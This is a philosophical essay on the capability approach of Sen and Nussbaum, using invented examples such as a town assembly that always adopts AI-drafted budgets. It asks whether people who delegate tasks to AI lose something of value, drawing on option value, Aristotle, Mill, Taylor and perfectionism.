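# Capabilities and functionings: judging a humanity that stops using its abilities

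## What is the difference between being able to do something and doing it?

The capability approach is a way of judging how well people's lives are going and how fairly a society treats its members, based on what people are able to do and to be. Other approaches are based on how much people own or how satisfied they feel. The economist Amartya Sen first proposed the capability approach in a lecture at Stanford University in 1979, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum later built a theory of justice on it. The United Nations Development Programme has used it as a broader measure of progress than income per head, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach*.

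The capability approach centers on the distinction between a capability, a real opportunity to do or be something, and a functioning, the doing or being itself. A woman who reads her own employment contract has the functioning of reading contracts. If she could read it but asks an AI system to read it for her, she has the capability without the functioning. This is an example of delegation, in which an AI system does a task that a person could do or could learn to do. People who delegate many tasks may keep all their options but use few of them. It is hard to tell from their income or satisfaction whether they have lost anything, since they may be as rich and content as before.

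### Why Sen looked past income and satisfaction

When Sen gave his lecture, the leading theories offered two measures of how well off a person is. Utilitarians used utility, usually understood as pleasure or the fulfilment of desire. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), used what he called primary goods, which he presumed every rational person wants: rights, liberties and opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. In *Equality of What?* (1979), Sen applied both measures to a man with a physical disability.

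Suppose that the disabled man gets half as much utility as his neighbour from any given income. A utilitarian wants the largest possible sum of utility and gives each further unit of income to whoever will get more utility from it, so the disabled man ends up with less income as well as less enjoyment. A theorist who gives priority to the person with the lowest total utility will help him, but only while he is unhappy. Sen therefore adds that the man has a jolly disposition, or a religious faith that reconciles him to his condition. His total utility is now as high as anyone's, and he no longer has a claim to help on this view. Rawls's measure gives him no claim either, because he has the same rights and income as other people and so lacks no primary good, even though he cannot get about. Sen argued that if the man has a claim to help, it must rest on something both measures leave out, which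 is whether he can do certain basic things, such as moving around, meeting his nutritional needs and taking part in the life of his community.

The argument works only if the reader agrees that the contented man has a claim at all, which someone who holds that only experience matters can deny. Sen (1985) made the point again in *The Standard of Living*, a pair of lectures at Cambridge, where he describes a person who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion or political propaganda has made satisfied with her lot. It is hard to believe that she is doing well. Sen counts happiness as a valuable achievement, but not the only one.

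Sen used a different kind of example to argue against judging living standards by income. Of two poor people, one has more money and eats more, but is more undernourished because he has a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease. Sen thinks this person plainly does not have the higher standard of living. The same can be true of countries. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, compared figures for 1984. South Africa's national product per head was $2,340, about seven times that of Sri Lanka ($360) or China ($310), but its life expectancy was 54 years, compared with 70 in Sri Lanka and 69 in China.

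None of this yields a single number to replace income, and Sen did not claim that it would. He conceded in 1979 that anyone who wants an overall index must decide how to weigh abilities such as mobility and nourishment against each other, and that the weights will depend on the society.

### Functionings, capabilities and the capability set

Sen often illustrates the difference with a bicycle. Two people own identical bicycles, and one has a disability that prevents her from riding. They have the same good, but only the other owner has the capability of cycling. When he takes the bus instead, he still has that capability but not the functioning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even if the disabled owner happened to find her bicycle delightful, she would still lack transport.

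A conversion factor is anything that affects what a person can do with a good they have. Some conversion factors are in the person's body. A pregnant woman, for example, needs more food than others to be equally well nourished. Other factors are in the surroundings, such as the climate or the state of the roads, and others are social. Sen often repeats Adam Smith's example that a person needs different clothes in different countries to appear in public without shame. Knowledge is a less common example of a conversion factor. A set of public accounts is more useful to a reader who understands them.

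A person's capability set, *Q*, contains every full combination of functionings that she could achieve. Each combination, *b*, covers where she lives, how well she eats, what work she does and so on. The life she actually leads is one member of *Q*. The set has to contain combinations rather than single functionings because some options exclude each other. For example, a mother may be able to take a full-time job or look after her baby all day, but not both.

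Sen at first used "capability" in the singular for this whole set, so each person had exactly one. Nussbaum and most later writers use the plural, with one capability for each functioning. In *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns illustrates the plural use with an example in which her sister invites her on a trip and she prefers to stay at home. She has the capability to travel but chooses not to have the functioning.

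The value of a capability set depends on how good its options are, not just how many it contains. Suppose a person ranks *x* above *y* and *y* above *z*. Sen holds that the set {*x*, *z*} then gives her more freedom than the set {*y*, *z*}, although each contains two options. By the same reasoning, a government that eradicates malaria enlarges people's capability without increasing the number of their options, since they can no longer choose to live in a malarial district.

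The example that has stayed with most readers is that of two people who do not eat. One is starving because she is very poor. The other goes without food for religious reasons and could eat if he wished. Sen stipulates that they are undernourished to exactly the same extent, so that a doctor who examined them would find no difference. In respect of nourishment they have the same functioning. They differ in capability, because the man who fasts has an alternative and the woman who starves has none. (Sen also considered writing the alternative into the description of the act, so that fasting and starving count as different "refined" functionings.)

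When someone does a thing, we know she was able to do it, but when she does not, we cannot tell whether she was unable or unwilling. In his 1987 lecture, Sen used life expectancy as a sign of freedom, even though it measures an achievement, on the grounds that people who have the option of living longer nearly always take it. That reasoning holds for few other options. If people commonly leave an option unused, figures on what they do will not show whether they still have it.

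### What a capability is made of

Nussbaum further divided capabilities into basic, internal and combined ones. Basic capabilities are the inborn equipment from which a person can develop more advanced abilities. A newborn child has the basic capability for language, though she cannot yet speak. Internal capabilities are developed skills or fitness, which Nussbaum calls "matured conditions of readiness". A combined capability is an internal capability together with the outside conditions needed to use it. A woman with healthy legs who has learned to walk has the internal capability to go for a walk. But, as Robeyns explains, she lacks the combined capability if the law forbids her to leave the house without a male relative, or if a hurricane is passing. Crooked Timber's *Unpacking functionings and capabilities* (2014) summarises combined capabilities as internal capabilities plus external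 circumstances. In Ethos' *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum* (2007), Nussbaum spoke of combining "internal formation with external possibility" and gave freedom of speech as an example.

A person can have either part without the other. An eloquent speaker under a censor has the internal capability but no chance to use it. A citizen may live under a constitution that protects speech but never have received the education to follow a public question or form a view on it. She has the external circumstances but little internal capability. Her right to join the debate is a formal option, something the rules allow a person to do whether or not she is able to.

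Robeyns objects to Nussbaum's term "internal capability". Most people who work with the approach use "capability" to mean a real opportunity, and the woman whom the law keeps indoors has no real opportunity to go for a walk, however strong her legs are. Her internal capability is therefore only a part of a capability, or a precondition for one, and Robeyns prefers to speak of skills, talents, character traits and abilities. Robeyns is surely right about the logic, but Nussbaum's term is still worth keeping as the name for a component, because the inner part can change while everything outside the person stays the same. For example, people can forget how to write their own contracts while the law still lets them do so. "Basic capability" needs more care, since Sen also uses it for the ability to reach a minimum level in such things as nutrition and shelter, below which a person counts as poor.

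Capabilities also vary in generality. Being able to get around is a general capability, and being able to drive a car is a specific one that serves it. Robeyns, who takes the distinction from the development economist Sabina Alkire, illustrates it with clothes. One society may require a sari and another a suit, but wearing either one draws on the general capability of dressing in a way that others find appropriate. People agree more readily about general capabilities than about specific ones. The level of description affects what counts as a loss. A man who gives up his driving licence loses a specific capability but keeps the general one if he lives in a city with good buses, whereas on a remote farm he may have lost both.

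### A town that never rejects its budget

In an invented example, a town's elected assembly must adopt a budget every year, and an AI system drafts it. The charter allows members to reject the draft, but in twenty years they never have. At least four situations could explain this record.

1. The members can write a budget, and do. Each year they draw up one of their own and compare it with the system's draft, and each year so far they have ended by preferring the draft.
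2. The members can write a budget and never do. They know how, they have the accounts and the staff, and they give the time to other business.
3. The members can produce a budget only with another AI system's help. If they rejected the draft, they would tell the other system what they wanted and adopt what it wrote.
4. The members may reject the draft, but nobody could write a replacement, and there is no other system to turn to.

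The assembly's minutes would look much the same in all four cases, with a draft, a vote and an adoption. Members have the functioning of writing budgets only in case 1. In case 2 they can write budgets but don't, so they have the capability without the functioning, like the man who fasts. In case 4 they have neither, like the woman who starves. Both comparisons apply only to writing budgets, and the town in case 4 may be doing very well on the system's drafts. Its members can still vote no, but they would have nothing to put in the draft's place, so their power to choose a different budget is at best formal.

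Whether the members in Case 3 have the capability depends on how one describes it. They lack the specific capability of writing a budget unaided, but they have the general capability of giving the town a different budget from the one before them, as long as the other system is available and does what they ask. In Nussbaum's terms, part of what used to be an internal capability now depends on external circumstances. This doesn't prove that the members have lost a capability, since people rely on external aids for many capabilities that everyone considers real. The man in Sen's first lecture could not get about, but if a wheelchair enabled him to do so, nobody would say that he only seemed mobile.

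Sen and Nussbaum devised their terms mainly for individuals, which complicates talk of what "the members" can do. In case 2, every member might know how to write a budget, or only one, a former accountant, might. The assembly could replace the draft either way, but if it relied on the accountant, it would lose that ability when she retired.

Sorting the cases this way shows which functionings and capabilities are missing, but whether their absence is bad depends on what people have reason to value. Sen treats the choice of which functionings to count as a value judgement. Nussbaum has listed ten central capabilities that she thinks every society should secure for its members up to a threshold. Sen declined to write such a list because he thought the people concerned should settle the matter by public argument. The town's residents could well disagree. A resident who cares only that the schools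 and roads get sensible funding will object to none of the four cases as long as the drafts stay good. One who thinks a town should govern itself will object to case 4 and perhaps to case 3. One who believes that self-government consists in doing the work will also object to case 2, although every member there is still able to write a budget.

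## What is an option worth if nobody ever takes it?

If the town whose members can write a budget but never do (case 2) slowly turned into the one where nobody can (case 4), its schools and roads would be no worse as long as the drafts stayed good. Since the 1960s, economists have studied the general problem of how to value a set of options when a person takes only one of them. In some of their answers the unused options are worth nothing, and in others each counts as much as the option taken.

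### Sen's model

Sen set out the problem formally in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). Schokkaert's *The capabilities approach* and Basu and López-Calva's *Functionings and Capabilities* (2002) restate the model, which relates the goods a person has to the life she could lead with them. Suppose a woman must decide whether to sign a job contract she has been offered.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
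|---|---|---|
| *x* | the goods she has | a copy of the contract and a subscription to an AI service |
| *c* | the function that turns goods into their characteristics, the same for every owner | the contract sets out terms in legal English; the service turns legal English into a plain summary |
| *f* | one way of using those characteristics | reading the contract herself, or giving it to the service |
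| *F* | all the ways of using them that are open to her | both of these |
| *b* | the functionings that result | understanding what she signs, having the evening free |
| *X* | all the bundles of goods she could get | with the subscription, without it, or with an hour of a lawyer's time |
| *Q* | every *b* she could reach | her capability set |
| *v* | the value of a given *b* | how good it is to understand the contract and have the evening free |

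The functionings she achieves are *b* = *f*(*c*(*x*)). Her capability set is

*Q* = {*b* : *b* = *f*(*c*(*x*)) for some *f* in *F* and some *x* in *X*}.

*Q* contains every result she could reach by picking a bundle of goods that she can get and a way of using it that she can manage.

Skill enters the model through *F*. Schokkaert gives the example of books, which do little for people who were never taught to read. *Q* can shrink if the woman forgets how to read contracts, because that removes one *f* from *F* even though she can still get all the same goods. It can also shrink if the company closes the service, which removes some bundles from *X* but leaves her skills unchanged.

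The function *v* ranks combinations of functionings, and Sen allows it to leave some pairs unranked. He also distinguishes it from utility, because valuing a life requires reflection, which being happy does not always require. But *v* applies to one combination at a time, so to say whether the woman is worse off when *Q* shrinks, we need a value for the whole set.

### Valuing a set by the option chosen

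The simplest rule values the set by the option the person chooses, assuming she chooses the best one. Sen calls this "elementary evaluation". Suppose the service's summary is worth 10 to the woman and her own reading is worth 7. She uses the service, so the set is worth 10. If she then forgets how to read contracts, the set is still worth 10. By this rule, she could lose every ability she does not use without reducing the set's value.

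Standard consumer theory works in the same way, as Sen pointed out in his 1987 lecture. If a consumer's budget shrinks but she can still afford the bundle she prefers, the theory counts her as no worse off, even if that bundle is now the only one she can buy. Sen accepted that this makes sense to someone who values freedom only for what it brings. But he objected that economists often go further and infer, without argument, from her unchanged choice that her freedom is unchanged too. How free a person is, how much her freedom adds to her well-being, and how much it should count in judging a society are separate questions. An economist could consistently hold that the consumer is less free than before but no worse off.

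An example in Foster's *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (2010) casts doubt on the second half of that position. Jill, a new graduate, becomes a civil engineer, her favourite occupation. In one version she picks it from a broad range of attractive careers, and in the other it is the only career open to her. Elementary evaluation treats the two versions as equally good. Most people would rather be the Jill with more options. Some may prefer this because she could change her mind, and others because they think having a choice is good in itself.

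The rule also depends on people choosing well, and Sen does not assume that they always choose what is best for their own well-being. Suppose the woman uses the service out of habit, when reading the contract herself would serve her better. She then loses something when she forgets how to read contracts if we value the set by its best option, but not if we value it by the option she takes.

### Counting the options

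Another possibility is to ignore what the options are and count them. Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu (1990) showed that three mild-looking assumptions leave no alternative. They assumed that:

1. any two sets with a single option each offer the same freedom, since neither offers a choice;
2. a set of two options offers more freedom than either option alone;
3. if we add the same new option to two sets, or remove the same option from both, their ranking does not change.

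Take four options, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. By the first assumption, {*a*} and {*c*} offer equal freedom, so by the third, {*a*, *b*} and {*b*, *c*} do too. Likewise, {*b*} and {*d*} are equal, so {*b*, *c*} and {*c*, *d*} are equal. So {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *d*} offer the same freedom, whatever the four options are. Similar steps show that larger sets of the same size offer equal freedom, and by the second assumption, larger sets offer more freedom than smaller ones.

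Counting options registers the loss of an unused ability, which elementary evaluation cannot, but it gives every option the same weight. In his reply, Sen imagined a person who would much rather walk home than hop. The first assumption implies that she is just as free if she may only hop as if she may only walk. Robeyns cites the philosopher Bernard Williams's contrast between being able to choose yet another brand of washing powder and being able to appear in public without shame. If we only count options, a woman who forgets how to read contracts has lost as much as one whose shop stops selling a brand of washing powder. If an AI service then offered her summaries in forty styles, she would count as having more options than before.

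Foster attributed the problem to the first assumption. He weakened the second to require only that adding an option not make a set worse, and he kept only the half of the third about adding options. The rankings that satisfy the revised assumptions all count options up to some limit and ignore any beyond it, and they still take no account of quality.

A ranking could combine the quality of the best option with the number of options. Suppose the woman could once read a contract herself or ask a colleague, and now she can only use the service, which is better than either. Her best option has improved, but she has fewer options. Foster describes three mixed rankings, which Pattanaik, Xu and Walter Bossert studied in 1993. If quality comes first and number only breaks ties, she is better off. If number comes first, she is worse off. The third ranks two sets of options only when quality and number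 give the same order, so it leaves her case undecided. This seems the most justified of the three, though it doesn't help her much.

Sen never settled on a ranking of this kind. In *Sen is not a capability theorist*, Baujard and Gilardone (2015) argue that he introduced capability as a step in his case against judging welfare by utility alone. Showing that capability is a better measure than utility does not show that it is the best one. On their reading, it would be a mistake to search his work for a formula that gives the value of an unused option.

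### Keeping an ability in case the service fails

David Kreps (1979) studied a more practical reason to care about unused options, which is that people do not always know what they will want. As Foster explains, if Jill's preferences were fixed and known in advance, the careers she was going to reject would add nothing for her. But suppose she thinks she is equally likely to end up preferring engineering or teaching, and that each career would be worth 10 to her if she prefers it and 6 if she does not. Engineering alone is then worth 8 to her on average, while having both options is worth 10. The option to teach is therefore worth 2 to her today, even if she spends her whole life as an engineer.

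This idea connects the earlier rules. Foster defines a ranking in which one set offers at least as much freedom as another only if its best option is at least as good under every preference the person might turn out to have. If she could have only one preference, the ranking is the same as elementary evaluation. If she could have any preference, one set ranks above another only if it contains everything in the other and more. Kenneth Arrow (1995) attached probabilities to the possible preferences and took an average. When all of them are equally likely, his method can reduce to counting. So counting is less silly than the hopping example makes it look, but it suits a person who has no idea what she will want, and few people are that uncertain about contracts or budgets.

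Burton Weisbrod described a similar idea, option value, in 1964. People who have never been inside their local hospital may be willing to pay to keep it open because they might need it one day. Economists call this willingness "option demand".

The same reasoning can put a price on an ability that a person has stopped using. Keep the earlier values, 10 for the AI service's work and 7 for doing the task oneself, but suppose that the service fails one time in ten and that its work is then worth 0. Someone who has only the service gets

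0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.0

on average. Someone who can also do the task herself gets

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 7 = 9.7.

Her ability is therefore worth 0.7 per task, although she uses it only one time in ten. This value justifies keeping it only if the upkeep, such as her practice time, amounts to less than 0.7 per task.

In general, the option value here is the failure rate multiplied by the value of what she could do instead. Suppose her ability fades through disuse until her own work is worth 3. (How fast abilities fade is an empirical matter.) The pair is then worth 9.3, and the ability 0.3. Practice preserves 0.7 if the ability would otherwise vanish, but only 0.4 (0.7 minus 0.3) if it would otherwise fade to 3. If practising reduces the value of each task by 0.5, she should therefore practise in the first case but not in the second.

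The value of the ability also falls as the service improves. If the service fails one time in a hundred, the ability is worth 0.07 per task, a tenth of what it was. Someone who repeats this calculation each year may reasonably practise less and less, which leaves her less prepared when the service fails. This is a mistake only if she has underestimated how often the service fails or how much harm a failure does.

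The sum also assumes that she notices the failure in time to do the task herself. If she notices only half of the failures, and the others still leave her with nothing, the ability is worth 0.35. Her fallback must also be available when she needs it, which is doubtful if it is another person's skill. Basu and López-Calva compare a party with a train compartment. The party has a hundred guests and ten chairs, and one chair stays empty because most people prefer to stand. The compartment has ten seats and a hundred ticket-holders, and one seat stays empty because everyone is too polite to take it. People behave the same way in both places, but while each guest is free to sit, it would be wrong to say so of each passenger. Similarly, each person in a town can fall back on its only solicitor while hardly anyone needs her, but they can't all do so on the day the AI service fails for the whole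 town.

Robeyns defines the "robustness" of a capability as the probability that a person could realise it if she tried. The usual definition suggests instead that a person either has a capability for certain or lacks it. With the service alone, the woman's capability of getting the task done has a robustness of 90%. If she can also do the task herself, and always notices when the service fails, it rises to 100%. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit argue that what matters to disadvantaged people is whether a functioning is secure, meaning that they can count on keeping it. On their view, the risk of losing it makes people worse off even if the loss never happens, so the woman who has only the service is worse off than the one who can also do the task herself, even over ten years in which the service happens never to fail.

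All these values come from the chance that something goes wrong or a preference changes. If the service never failed and the woman was sure she would always prefer it, her ability would have no option value. The calculation leaves out any value in having a choice as such.

### Is a choice worth having for its own sake?

Sen gave one reason to think an option can have value even if nobody takes it. Choosing may itself be a functioning that people value, and he noted that Aristotle saw the ability to choose as one of the things that distinguish humans from animals. If so, a person loses something when her alternatives vanish, even if she keeps doing what she did before.

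Sen also gave an example in which removing the unchosen options changes the choice. Someone prefers *The Times* to any other newspaper. The government then orders everyone to read nothing but *The Times*, and he chooses some other paper, or none. His behaviour is understandable, but it breaks a common rule of rational choice in economics, which requires a person who picks *x* from a large set to pick *x* from any smaller set that contains it. However, the example is persuasive in large part because the reader is defying a government order, and Sen allowed that there may be something especially bad about one person deliberately taking away another's freedom. Nobody gives an order when a person's ability fades through disuse, so the example lends less support to the claim that this person has lost something.

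The political philosopher Ian Carter places more weight on choice than this. In *Is the Capability Approach Paternalist?* (2014), he argues that capability theorists move between accounts of how the value of functionings relates to that of capabilities because they want to avoid both paternalism and fetishism. A government that promotes functionings steers people towards a particular way of living, so anti-paternalists emphasise capabilities. Fetishism is the error of treating a means as if it mattered in itself, and Sen had accused Rawls of something like it over primary goods. A critic could say the same of someone who prizes capabilities that nobody ever turns into functionings, so anti-fetishists emphasise functionings.

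Carter examines three such accounts and how paternalistic each is, then offers a fourth, in which freedom also has a "non-specific" value that does not depend on which options it contains. Money is a rough comparison, since people want some even when they cannot say what they will buy. Carter claims that only the fourth account removes all paternalism from the capability approach. If the value of freedom depends entirely on which options are good, somebody has to decide which ones are good. He adds that any reasons capability theorists may have for rejecting this account do not come from the capability approach itself.

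If Carter is right, anyone who loses an ability loses something of value, even if the ability was useless and a reliable machine replaced it. But the same account gives value to every option a person gains. An AI service may let someone who has lost one ability translate letters, draft a will and check a tax return, none of which she could do before. She could well have more freedom overall. Non-specific value therefore gives no reason to prefer the old ability to the new options. Anyone who argues that reading contracts matters more than what replaced it must explain what is good about reading contracts, and so make the judgement that Carter's account was meant to avoid.

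### Refined functionings

Sen's idea of refined functionings, which he used to distinguish fasting from starving, can take account of choice without ranking sets directly. He writes *x*/*S* for choosing *x* from the set *S*. If the set shrinks to *T*, the person may still do *x*, but what she achieves is now *x*/*T*. The assemblies in cases 2 and 4 therefore have different refined functionings, even if they adopt identical drafts.

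The difference matters more for some acts than for others. A man who fasts may prefer fasting to eating normally but have no wish to go hungry when there is no food to refuse. If the food disappears, he can no longer fast, so he loses what he chose. Approving a budget may be similar, since a vote in favour is hardly a decision if the members could not have done anything else. A woman who has an AI service read a contract because she wants her evening free seems different, since she gets the same evening whether or not she could have read it herself.

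In *Capabilities, Functionings and Refined Functionings* (2006), the economist Marc Fleurbaey defends refined functionings against a measure that looks only at capability sets. Supporters of the capability approach often say that their approach contains at least as much information as a measure of achievements and also takes account of freedom. Fleurbaey disputes the claim about information and argues that both considerations favour refined functionings. A capability set lists what a person could do, but not which of those things she does. Two people with the same set may end up with very different lives, as Schokkaert notes, and they count as equally well off only if we hold them fully responsible for their choices. A pure capability measure cannot distinguish case 1, where the members write budgets, from case 2, where they only could. It needs to only if doing the work has a value of its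 own. Basu and López-Calva also conclude that a full assessment needs both the set and the option chosen from it.

Fleurbaey's approach also has a practical advantage. Nobody can observe an option a person did not take, but there is often evidence of whether she had a choice. Fleurbaey suggests looking at achievements such as education, income and social relations to tell real freedoms from formal ones. Researchers can also ask people directly. Schokkaert describes a questionnaire with more than sixty indicators of capability, which has been used in national surveys in Britain and Argentina. Such answers are probably least reliable for abilities people no longer use. Someone who last read a contract ten years ago may sincerely but wrongly report that she still can.

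Even with refined functionings, someone still has to rank the options and say how much better *x*/*S* is than *x*/*T*. Kotaro Suzumura and Xu (1999) looked at preferences over pairs made up of an option and the set it comes from. They showed that three simple assumptions again lead to counting, so that a person who gets the same thing in two situations prefers the one in which she could reject more alternatives. Basu and López-Calva object that some of these pairs make little sense. If a person prefers *z* to *x*, she will not choose *x* when *z* is available, so it is unclear what "choosing *x* from {*x*, *z*}" means for her.

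Time is a problem for both kinds of measure. A person's options at fifty depend heavily on what she did when she was young, and Schokkaert asks how long people should remain responsible for their earlier mistakes. A clerk who hands all her drafting to an AI system at twenty-five has the same capability set at that age as a colleague who goes on drafting. A measure based only on the set won't distinguish between them until the clerk can no longer draft. It will then show a loss, but not whether she chose it, or whether she knew at twenty-five that she was choosing it.

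## Does a good life require using one's abilities?

The assembly members in case 2 can write a budget but never do. Their ability would be useful if the AI system failed, but that is a reason to keep the ability, not to use it. Many philosophers have held that using one's abilities is itself part of a good life. If they are right, something is missing in case 2 even if the system never fails. To test this claim on its own, suppose the members' skill would last forever without practice. They would then be as able as the members in case 1 and differ only in not doing the work.

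### A society of sleepers

Nussbaum wants governments to secure capabilities and let people decide which to use. Still, in *Creating Capabilities* (2011), she concedes that capabilities matter partly because they can lead to functionings. It would be odd to call a society good for giving people many capabilities if they never functioned at all and, in her words, "slept all through life"; the capabilities would be "pointless and idle". But she also values capabilities in themselves, as "spheres of freedom and choice", so she rejects elementary evaluation, which values a set of options only by its best one.

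The political philosopher Jessica Begon (2017), in *Capabilities for All?*, quotes Nussbaum's sentence without the words about sleeping, as evidence that Nussbaum values functionings as well as capabilities. Nussbaum was describing people who use none of their capabilities, but the shortened sentence could seem to mean that any capability is pointless if nobody uses it. A library would be pointless if nobody ever opened any of its books, but that doesn't make each unopened book pointless. Begon also quotes an earlier remark of Nussbaum's, from 2000, that we could hardly applaud a life with "no functioning of any kind", whatever opportunities it contained. Neither remark gives a reason to object to case 2, where the members do plenty of other things.

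Sleepers are also a strange example of people who do not function. Nussbaum counts good health and lying peacefully in the grass as functionings, and someone who slept all her life could still have the functionings of being healthy and well nourished. If her life still seems wasted, it must be because she does nothing or because she experiences nothing. A person who is awake and has AI systems do her work still has experiences, so only doing nothing could count against her life.

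### Aristotle on having and using

Aristotle also used a sleeper in *Nicomachean Ethics* to argue that having an ability is not enough. He was looking for the chief human good, which people generally call happiness and identify with living well. One candidate was virtue, meaning excellence of character or intellect. Aristotle objected that a man could have virtue while asleep, or while doing nothing all his life, and nobody would call him happy "unless he were maintaining a thesis at all costs". He concluded that the good must lie in using virtue, and compared this to the Olympic Games, where the crowns go to people who compete and not to the strongest and most beautiful.

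Aristotle also made a more general argument. A lyre-player's good, as a lyre-player, lies in playing well. If human beings as such also have a characteristic activity, it cannot be growth, which plants share, or perception, which animals share. Aristotle concluded that it must be a life guided by reason. A person can have reason without exercising it, and he thought that such a life more properly means exercising it. He therefore held that the human good is activity in accordance with virtue, over a complete life.

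The two examples are not very convincing. A man who sleeps all his life misses every conversation and pleasure as well as every chance to act well, so our pity for him does not show that inactivity itself makes his life bad. A better test would be a man who is awake, sociable and content but leaves most of his skills unused. Many people would call him happy. A crown at the Games is a prize for winning, so only competitors can get one, but it is less obvious that a good life is a prize. The argument from characteristic activity does not depend on either example, but it assumes that whatever is distinctive of human beings determines what is good for each of them, which many philosophers deny.

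Someone who accepts the whole argument need not think that the members should write their own budget. Aristotle begins the book by observing that some activities are ends in themselves, while others aim at a product that is better than the activity, as shipbuilding aims at a ship. Similarly, people draft a budget mainly to have one. He also remarks that in many actions we use friends, riches and political power as instruments, so he did not think that people act only when they do everything themselves. The members can exercise justice in deciding who should pay for the roads, whoever writes the draft. If they let the system decide that too, they are closer to Aristotle's inactive man, at least in this part of their lives.

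### Mill on choosing

The philosopher John Stuart Mill was more concerned with choices than with tasks. In chapter 3 of *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that perception, judgement, mental activity and even moral preference are "exercised only in making a choice". In Mill's view, a person who does something because it is the custom makes no choice, so he gets no practice in seeing or wanting what is best, even if the custom is wise and suits him. A person who plans his own life needs observation to see, judgement to foresee, and firmness to keep to his decision, and he exercises these qualities in proportion to how much of his conduct he decides for himself.

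Mill gave two reasons for caring whether people use their abilities. The first is that mental and moral powers, like muscles, improve only with use, much as Aristotle thought that people become builders by building. This cannot explain what is wrong in case 2 if the members' skill lasts without practice. The second is that it matters what kind of people we are, as well as what we do. Mill admitted that someone might be guided along a good path without using any of these faculties, and asked what his "comparative worth as a human being" would be. He offers little argument here for readers who are not already inclined to agree. He doubted that he had convinced the people who most needed convincing, and went on to argue that well-developed people are also useful to others.

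Mill then imagined machines, "automatons in human form", that could build houses, grow corn, fight battles, try legal cases and even say prayers. He wrote that exchanging even the imperfect men and women of his day for them would be a considerable loss. His point does not apply directly to AI, because he was imagining machines in place of people. The assembly members in case 2 are still there and have more time than before. Whether they have lost anything depends on what they do with that time.

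Mill also did not want people to work everything out for themselves. He called it absurd to live as if nobody had learned anything before we were born, and he preferred an intelligent following of custom to a blind one. An assembly member who compares the draft budget with what the town needs and then votes for it is using her judgement, even though she did not write it. A member who votes for it because the assembly always approves the draft makes no choice in Mill's sense. The description of case 2 fits both members, but Mill would object only to the second, because she does not think about the budget.

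### Freedom as opportunity and freedom as exercise

Another argument for using one's abilities comes from the theory of freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* quotes the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's questions about two kinds of liberty. Negative liberty concerns the area within which others leave a person to do or be what he can, and positive liberty concerns who or what determines that he does one thing rather than another.

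The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor built on Berlin's distinction in *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1985), first published in 1979. On what he called an opportunity concept of freedom, a person is free if nothing stops her from acting, whether or not she acts. On an exercise concept, she is free only to the extent that she directs her own life. A capability is a kind of opportunity, so if Taylor was right that freedom involves exercise, a person could have a large capability set and still not be very free.

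Taylor began from the fact that some obstacles to freedom matter more than others. A country that bans religion is not free just because it has few traffic lights, even if traffic lights stop people more often than a ban on worship would. To judge how free someone is, we therefore need to know which of her purposes are important. But she may be mistaken about that, and fear or spite may keep her from what she most wants. So freedom requires her to direct herself by exercising self-understanding, moral discrimination and self-control.

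The capability approach can accept part of Taylor's argument without requiring people to use their abilities. A man who is too frightened to speak in public lacks an internal capability, so he also lacks the combined capability, whatever the law permits. Taylor also argues that people must actually direct themselves. But suppose a woman finds contracts boring, judges an AI service reliable enough, and decides to leave them to it. She directs herself in making that decision, and she can keep running her own life without reading another contract.

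Taylor's essay also mentions theories, descended from Rousseau and Marx, in which freedom lies partly in collective control over the common life. On such a theory, whether the town in case 2 is free depends partly on whether its members control its spending. They do if they study each draft and would reject a bad one, even if they never have to. If they would approve anything, they do not control the spending, although they could start to tomorrow.

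### Perfectionism and Nussbaum's reply

Perfectionists hold that a life goes well to the extent that a person develops and exercises human capacities, whether or not she enjoys it. The philosopher Thomas Hurka's *Perfectionism* (1993) bases this view on a theory of human nature in which the important capacities are physical ability, theoretical reason and practical reason. These are very general, so an assembly member can exercise practical reason by writing budgets, running a business or bringing up a child. In *Games and the Good* (2006), Hurka argued that success at something difficult is good in itself, even if the goal is as trivial as getting a ball into a hole. If so, a woman who let AI systems do all her useful work could make up for much of the loss by taking up chess or mountaineering. On this view, her life would be worse if she took up nothing, even if she enjoyed it just as much.

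Nussbaum once held a view closer to this. Begon recounts that Nussbaum first chose her central capabilities by looking for the things without which we would not count a life as human. Some critics objected that if a capability is on her list because the functioning is valuable, she should also care whether people achieve the functioning. Begon cites Fleurbaey, Richard Arneson and G. A. Cohen, among others, as making this kind of objection.

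Nussbaum argues that people hold different religious and secular views about how to live, so a government that promoted functionings would have to take sides. She sees a "huge moral difference" between promoting health and promoting the capability for health, because only the second respects people's choices about their lives. In her 2000 book, she gave the example of a person who has opportunities for play but chooses to be a workaholic.

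This is an answer about what governments should do. Nussbaum deliberately offers no complete account of a good life, and she asks citizens to accept her list for political purposes only. She could agree with Hurka that the workaholic's life is worse because it contains no play, and still deny that the state may act on that judgement. So respect for choice gives the town a reason not to interfere with the members in case 2, but it does not show that they are living as well as they could. A friend could consistently defend their right to leave the budget to the system and still think it a pity that they do.

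Arneson wanted Nussbaum to pay more attention to functionings, but he has also argued that a life can go well without some of the functionings on her list. The list includes living in relation to other species, for example, but a scholar who takes no interest in animals may do very well through her work and friendships. Peter Vallentyne argues in *Capabilities vs. Opportunities for Well-being* that nobody needs to sing beautifully to live well, but that doing so can greatly improve a person's life. If both are right, we cannot say in general which abilities people have to use, because that depends on what using them would add to a particular life. Reading their own contracts would probably add very little to most people's lives, but an assembly member who loves arguing about public money may be missing a great deal if she no longer does it.

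### Benefits that need no effort

Cohen also had a different objection to the capability approach: it already puts too much emphasis on activity. In a 1993 essay, he called Sen's picture of well-being too "athletic". Sen wrote as if goods benefit people by enabling them to do things, but many benefits require nothing of the recipient. Food nourishes a baby who uses no ability in being fed. A person whose district no longer has malaria is better off, even if she did nothing to get rid of it. Many of the benefits of AI would be of this kind. A well-drafted contract protects a worker who has never read it, and children learn in schools funded by the town's budget, whoever wrote that budget.

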